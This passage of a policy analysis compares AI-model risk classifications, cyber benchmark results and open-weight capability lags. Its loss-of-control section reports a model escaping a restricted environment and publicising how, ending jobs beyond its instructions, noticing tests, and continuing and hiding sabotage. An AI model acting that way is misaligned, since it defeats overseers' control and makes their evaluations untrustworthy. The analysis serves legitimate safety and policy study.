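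| EU systemic-risk model | More than 10^25 operations, or Commission designation | Compute estimate, benchmarks, number of users | Developer notifies; Commission decides | Models on the EU market | Testing, incident reports, security; fines | Developer can contest the class or seek reassessment |
| California frontier model | More than 10^26 operations; main duties also need $500 million in revenue | Compute and revenue figures | Statute, enforced by the attorney general | Developers of such models | Published safety framework and reports; penalties | Only by changing the law |

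Compute is the easiest criterion for outsiders to check but the least reliable indicator of danger. No capability-based designation has a published score that determines whether a model belongs in the class.

The consequences also begin at different times. OpenAI's Critical level restricts work on a model in development, Google's misuse safeguards must be in place before external release, and Anthropic's retention rule starts when customers use the model. The export control came three days after launch.

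Only the EU gives a developer a procedure for leaving a class. Anthropic, by contrast, could leave Fable 5 on its list indefinitely.

### Three models in every class

Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were all on sale in November 2026. They fall into the classes as follows:

| Class | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Covered Model | Yes | No | Not applicable |
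| OpenAI cybersecurity level | Not applicable | Not applicable | Critical |
| Chemical and biological thresholds | Probably CB-1, not CB-2 | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 | High |
| Google CCL | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| US covered frontier model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but OpenAI submitted it for review |
| June 2026 export control | No | No | No |
| EU systemic-risk model | Probably | Probably | Probably |
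| California frontier model | Probably | Probably | Probably |

The weapons entry for Fable 5.2 is inferred from Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5.2, the version for approved partners. The EU and California entries are inferred from how advanced the models are, not from compute figures. All three models came out after the government withdrew the export control.

Each developer rates only its own models, so many entries are "not applicable". OpenAI would probably rate Opus 5.5 at least High in cybersecurity if it were an OpenAI model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, judged that Claude Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High, and Opus 5.5 has since equalled or beaten a later Mythos model on Anthropic's cyber tests. Whether Opus 5.5 would be rated Critical is unknown. Astra would easily fit Anthropic's definition of a Covered Model, since it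 was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at writing exploits. If Anthropic had made Astra and designated it, customers would by default have lost zero data retention.

Two models released in April 2026 show how much a model's designation depends on its developer's policy. On the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step network attack, GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 in the institute's first report and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and released it with the safeguards required at that level. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities triggered no requirements under it.

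Anterola and colleagues treat this as a gap that a common threshold would close. OpenAI's formal threshold did make its decision easier to check, but Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview more tightly than OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5.

Even a single model can get different treatment. The Commerce Department exempted approved users of Mythos 5 from its control but kept the control on Fable 5. The difference seems to have depended on who received the model rather than on its ability. Anthropic's list similarly seems to follow the product line.

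### Step-up as a criterion

A model can be dangerous without improving on its predecessor. If OpenAI released a successor to Astra with the same hacking ability, the new model would be just as useful to an attacker. A new developer's first model can also be dangerous, though it has no predecessor to compare it with.

Small steps can also add up unnoticed. Suppose that a developer counts a 30% gain over its previous model as substantial, then releases five models that each improve by 15%:

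1.15^5 ≈ 2.0

The fifth model is twice as capable as the model that preceded the series, but none of the five qualified for designation. A rival that made the same progress in one release would have to designate its model. Whether a model is designated therefore depends on the developer's release schedule. Anthropic, for example, released three versions of Fable between June and November.

A fixed baseline avoids this problem. Anterola and colleagues use one in a test for AI that speeds up AI research. They calculate how fast a developer's models are improving:

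rate = (new model's score − earlier model's score) ÷ time between them

The test is met if the rate is at least five times the developer's rate in a fixed earlier period, measured over at least three months. If the baseline moved with each new model, steady acceleration would keep raising it, and the test might never detect a break in the trend.

They applied the test to Mythos Preview, using scores they read from a chart in Anthropic's system card. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's capability index, and Opus 4.5 had scored 145 when it came out 134 days earlier:

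(161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate had been about 16.4 points a year, so progress had become about 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times. Yet Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The two judgements are compatible because the test covers overall ability, and the model stood out mainly in cybersecurity.

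The criterion's main advantage is that it needs no absolute scale, which helps when models have nearly maxed out the existing tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to their maximum scores, which was one reason the two models looked similar. Newer, harder benchmarks then revealed a large gap, which people could see without deciding what score counted as dangerous.

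Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, which mostly measures the ability to write exploits. On the index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in scores since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

A comparison still needs at least one benchmark that is hard enough for both models. Epoch found none for discovering flaws in source code, so it could not tell how far Mythos Preview had advanced at that task.

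Epoch's index solves the problem of developers comparing models only with their own earlier work, because it includes models from several companies. A developer could define a step-up as a certain number of months ahead of the industry's trend, and outsiders could check it. But the trend keeps rising. A model exactly on Epoch's trend line would match Mythos Preview by about November 2026 without being a step-up, so only a fixed threshold would cover it.

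### When rivals catch up

Anthropic could not expect its lead in hacking ability to last long. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general improvements rather than specialised cyber training. Other developers are pursuing the same improvements. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's full attack simulations, and that the institute concluded the recent gains were not confined to one family of models.

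Even after OpenAI catches up, it can guard against misuse by monitoring its own users. Open-weight models are harder to guard because anyone can download them and run them privately. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

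The estimate comes from matching each open model with an older closed model that performed about as well:

- On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.
- On the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier in cybersecurity.

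DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was therefore probably more than seven months. AISI considers the long simulations weaker evidence than the short tasks because it used fewer simulations than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Counting 4 to 7 months from April 2026 would mean open-weight models as capable as Mythos Preview between August and November. That is probably too soon. If Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were roughly on the industry's trend and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of it, open models would need 11 to 14 months:

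7 + 4 = 11, and 7 + 7 = 14

That would put them level between March and June 2027. The calculation is rough because it combines two different sets of tests and assumes the lag stays the same. A later result fits the slower estimate better. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models on offensive tasks. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

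Contract terms are hard to enforce on a model that people can download. Anthropic's retention rule works because every prompt passes through servers that Anthropic or a cloud provider controls. A downloaded model runs on the user's machines, so the developer can't store prompts, suspend accounts or recall copies. Users can also remove the model's trained refusals. The developer could prohibit attacks in a licence, but it would rarely learn of a breach, and criminals have little reason to comply.

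Rules that apply before release still have some effect. For example, the EU's testing duties cover models that a developer supplies free of charge. But if the Commission later ordered such a model off the market, existing copies would remain in use.

Once an open-weight model matches Fable 5, attackers can switch to it to avoid monitoring. The retention rule would then provide less protection, while law-abiding customers would still have their data stored. The rule would still catch attackers who prefer a hosted service or use a stolen account. Price is unlikely to keep attackers on hosted services, since AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with either Opus model.

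AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. A designation is useful in the same way while it keeps an ability scarce, because it gives people time to fix their software. Anthropic has not said that it would review a designation once the ability is no longer scarce.

### Research on common thresholds

Developers' frameworks share an outline but differ in the details, according to researchers who have compared them. In December 2025, METR found that nine of twelve published policies had capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development.

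*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so a large part of the shortfall was not due to immature science.

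Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues also warned that companies could weaken their standards together if they measured risk relative to competitors, as OpenAI and Google partly do.

These scores are based on companies' written policies rather than their conduct, and the scoring involved judgement. They predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, so the 34% doesn't describe its current policy.

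The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that many frameworks don't connect a capability to the harm it could do. A reader can therefore infer how much risk a company accepts only from its response, such as delaying a release.

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive minimum thresholds that every company could share. They compared the wording used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's High threshold and Google's CCL describe roughly the same harm, but OpenAI's Critical threshold has no equivalent at the other two companies. For biological weapons, the three companies' lower thresholds are similar.

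They also report that Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that the wording of CB-2 at the time, taken at face value, already applied to many models, and said it would probably revise it. Because Anthropic said this well before it released Mythos 5, the timing of the May revision is somewhat less suspicious.

To put different cyber thresholds on one scale, they estimate the harm each would allow:

expected annual harm = attempted attacks × chance of success × harm per successful attack

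They start from an estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage. By their calculation, unrestricted public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year. To bring that below $1 billion, a figure borrowed from California's law, access controls would have to reduce attackers' use of the model to about 1.5% of what it would be under public access:

1 ÷ 67.9 ≈ 1.5%

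These numbers illustrate the method and are too uncertain to set policy. Most of the inputs are the researchers' assumptions, and the model leaves out the help AI gives defenders. The $1 billion figure in California's law applies to a single incident, not a year's total.

Their proposed cyber threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. Developers would have to add safeguards to any model that could complete the 32-step attack at all, within a fixed computing budget. They chose this point because no model released before 2026 had done it. The rule applies when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero, but with the type of interval they name, a single success is enough. The number of attempts therefore matters a great deal. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would trigger the rule in about 40% of tests with 10 attempts and 92% of tests with 50:

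1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%, and 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

They say testers should fix the number of attempts in advance but don't propose a number. With an agreed number, the rule would be much easier to audit than any developer's current definition.

Researchers could not set a similar threshold for biological weapons because no single existing test covers the whole process, is hard enough for current models and has been validated across companies. Such attacks are also too rare for them to check their estimates against real cases.

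Even an agreed threshold would need someone to enforce it. California can penalise a company for violating the company's own framework, but not for failing to meet a shared standard.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also criticises existing thresholds, because they specify what developers should do as models become more capable but give little guidance on who should be allowed to use those capabilities. The paper proposes using the same thresholds to assign users to levels of access. Glasswing, Daybreak and Fairwind already sort users, but their developers decide whom to admit, in some cases with the government's involvement. Shared access levels could let a hospital or an independent researcher know in advance whether they would qualify.

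### Judging Mythos by loss of control

Anthropic's Covered Models definition is about people who misuse a model. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers should instead look at what such a model does when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits.

Much of their evidence comes from Anthropic's system card. An early version of Mythos Preview escaped a restricted environment and publicised how it had done so. In another case, staff asked the model to end one job and it ended others too. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested, so the results have the same weakness as Astra's.

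In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview did not begin sabotage on its own. But when testers placed it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued twice as often as its predecessors did, and usually hid what it was doing.

Anthropic says that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions and that the released model was greatly improved. It rated the risk of significant harm from the model's own misaligned actions as very low, though higher than for previous models. It acknowledged that reckless and deceptive behaviour had not completely disappeared.

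The attack on Hugging Face three months later, which no malicious user directed, strengthened the case for taking this risk seriously. But Verma and Tkeshelashvili are less persuasive when they suggest replacing the focus on misuse, because criminals would still want Mythos Preview's exploits even if the model never exceeded its instructions. OpenAI's Critical level seems the better approach because it covers both kinds of harm. Under Anthropic's definition or the NSA's test, a model that has modest hacking skills but often ignores limits could go undesignated.

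Their most useful proposal is that developers release models in stages, monitor them in use and renew the authorisation regularly. Anthropic, by contrast, has designated each Covered Model once, on the day it launched.

### The marketing charge

In April 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing. On a podcast, he compared its handling of Mythos to announcing that you have built a bomb and then selling people a $100 million shelter (HotNews.ro, *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*). He also said that some very dangerous models would need different kinds of release. Five months later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and limited access to the model's cyber abilities.

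Anthropic gave the $100 million in Project Glasswing to its partners as usage credit, so the comparison has that one detail backwards. Free credit can also attract future customers, though.

Critics without a competing product have made similar points. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that warnings of extinction can also advertise the technology's power. In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man*, Om (2026) objects that Anthropic wants people to accept its account of the model without checking it, and notes that the model's name originally meant "a story you receive rather than verify".

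Outsiders did check much of the evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI concluded that the jump in writing exploits was real, and its index includes results from the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

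Covered Model status would also be an odd way to advertise, because the retention rule that comes with it kept some banks and law firms from using the models. If Anthropic wanted the label mainly for publicity, it would probably have given it to Opus 5.5 as well. This reply doesn't refute Serazio's argument, because an accurate warning can still be good for business.

Om's objection also applies more strongly to the designation than to the model. Independent testers can measure how well Mythos writes exploits, but they can't compare the result with a threshold that Anthropic hasn't published.
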